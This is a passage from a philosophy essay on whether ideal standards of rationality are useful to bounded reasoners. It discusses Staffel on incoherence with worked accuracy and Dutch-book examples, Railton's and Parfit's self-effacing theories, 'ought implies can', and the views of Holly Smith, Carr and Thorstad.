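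Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, argues that being less incoherent is better because it generally makes one's beliefs more accurate and better at guiding action. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, summarizes the central result: for any incoherent set of beliefs, some small move towards coherence is guaranteed to make the beliefs more accurate and to reduce how much a bookmaker could win from them. Konek thinks Staffel's strategy needs only a small change.

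Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. They would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, so they are certain to lose 20 cents. Lowering both figures to 55% reduces the loss to 10 cents. It also makes their beliefs more accurate by a common measure, which squares the difference between each degree of belief and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adds the results. That total falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whether or not it rains.

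Not every move towards coherence is this safe. If the same person stayed 60% confident of rain and lowered the other figure to 40%, they would be coherent, but their inaccuracy would rise to 0.72 if it stayed dry.

A belief that someone can't change causes a second-best problem. Suppose someone can't help being 70% confident of rain, although their evidence supports 50%. To be coherent, they would have to be 30% confident that it will stay dry, but the evidence supports 50% for that too. Going by the evidence, their expected inaccuracy is 0.58 if they choose 30% and 0.54 if they choose 50%, so they can't both be coherent and minimize their expected inaccuracy. This is consistent with Staffel's result, which is only that some small move is an improvement, because that move may involve the belief they can't change.

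Daoust gives a more elaborate case with three beliefs. When an added constraint rules out one of the two ideal ratios, the believer does best by violating the other as well. But "best" here means closest to the ideal on a measure based on Staffel's, so the believer should still get as close as possible by that measure.

Whether closeness is worth anything also depends on the good being pursued. A guess that gets 39 of a safe's 40 digits right doesn't open the safe. *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of Staffel's book, distinguishes goods that bring more benefit the closer one gets from winner-take-all goods such as a dream job, where being the second choice is worth nothing.

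Logical facts pose a harder problem. Someone who is 50% confident that the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi is 1 would be more coherent, and more accurate, if they moved towards the right answer. The improvement Staffel promises exists, but they would have to compute the digit to find it. Her argument shows that an exact definition can be worth approaching even if nobody can reach it, but it doesn't provide a procedure for doing so.

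### Theories that people shouldn't reason with

Moral philosophers have also considered whether a standard could be correct even if using it would do harm. Bales had already separated what makes an act right from how to decide. Peter Railton developed the idea in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), which describes a "sophisticated consequentialist" who is committed to acting for the best but doesn't insist on deciding by calculating consequences. Someone who helps a spouse out of affection may do more good than someone who works out each time whether helping is optimal.

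Railton also imagined a demon who would punish humanity terribly unless people reasoned in the way Kant recommended. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase their theory from human memory. He didn't think this would make the theory false, because what makes a theory true is different from what makes it good to accept.

Derek Parfit called such theories self-effacing in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. It is rational for the man to take a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, because threats then no longer work on him. Drescher's problem is similar, because an agent may do better by arranging not to use all its computing power.

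This defence answers the objection that reasoning with a definition goes badly, but only if the definition already implies which option is best. Ordinary expected utility meets that condition in the robbery, where it favours taking the drug. If part of a theory is unspecified, the theory can't imply that agents should use a different one. Railton's and Parfit's arguments therefore don't support an ideal that someone has only named, or UDT in problems where the verdict depends on M.

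### Does "ought" imply "can"?

According to a principle often credited to Kant, people ought to do something only if they can do it. If nobody can work out the best move in chess, it may seem to follow that nobody ought to play that move.

The answer depends on what "can" means. A player can physically make the best move, and one who chooses at random from 30 legal moves has at least a 1 in 30 chance of doing so. But the player can't reliably identify which move is best. The difference is clearer in Rabin's game, where the second player is always able to say a winning number, but no program can always find one.

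If "can" in "ought implies can" only requires that the option be available, the principle is compatible with these definitions, though it rules out a duty to choose the best option when there is none, as in a contest to name the largest number. If "can" requires a reliable method, the principle also rules out a duty to play perfect chess. But a definition of optimality doesn't have to impose a duty. A teacher may need a complete answer key to mark an exam that no student could finish. The key would be correct even though it would be unfair to blame students for not finishing.

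Holly Smith's *Making Morality Work* (2018) examines a stronger demand, that people should be able to use a moral principle to make decisions even when they are mistaken or uncertain about the facts. She distinguishes three responses. The "austere" response is that usability has nothing to do with whether a principle is correct. The "pragmatic" response is that we must replace a principle nobody can use with one that people can use. Smith prefers a "hybrid" response, which keeps an ideal principle to determine what is right and adds simpler rules for making decisions.

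The hybrid response fits chess well, with backward induction as the ideal and counting material as one of the simpler rules. But if people should use whichever rules bring them closest to the ideal, they need to know which rules those are, and working that out may be as hard as making the original decision. The pragmatic response, that we should reject ideals people can't use, counts against bounded optimality as well as backward induction, because nobody knows how to find the best chess program for a given computer.

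Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022) defends theories of perfectly rational belief against the charge that they are irrelevant to people. She argues that ideal theories, which ignore human limits, and non-ideal theories, which take them into account, involve different kinds of evaluation and need not conflict. Someone who is 50% confident about a remote digit of pi falls short of logical omniscience but may still be doing as well as anyone could. Both judgments can be true, as long as the first isn't meant as criticism of the person for not doing better.

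David Thorstad's *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024) is about the judgment that takes limits into account. He evaluates a way of inquiring by its consequences, and treats what people should believe afterward as a separate question. A person could therefore be right to stop after one simulated coin toss even though more tosses would have given a better estimate. This changes what we ask of a procedure, but we still need a definition, because we can't say that one way of inquiring has better consequences than another without a standard of better and worse. The inquirer doesn't have to be able to calculate that standard.
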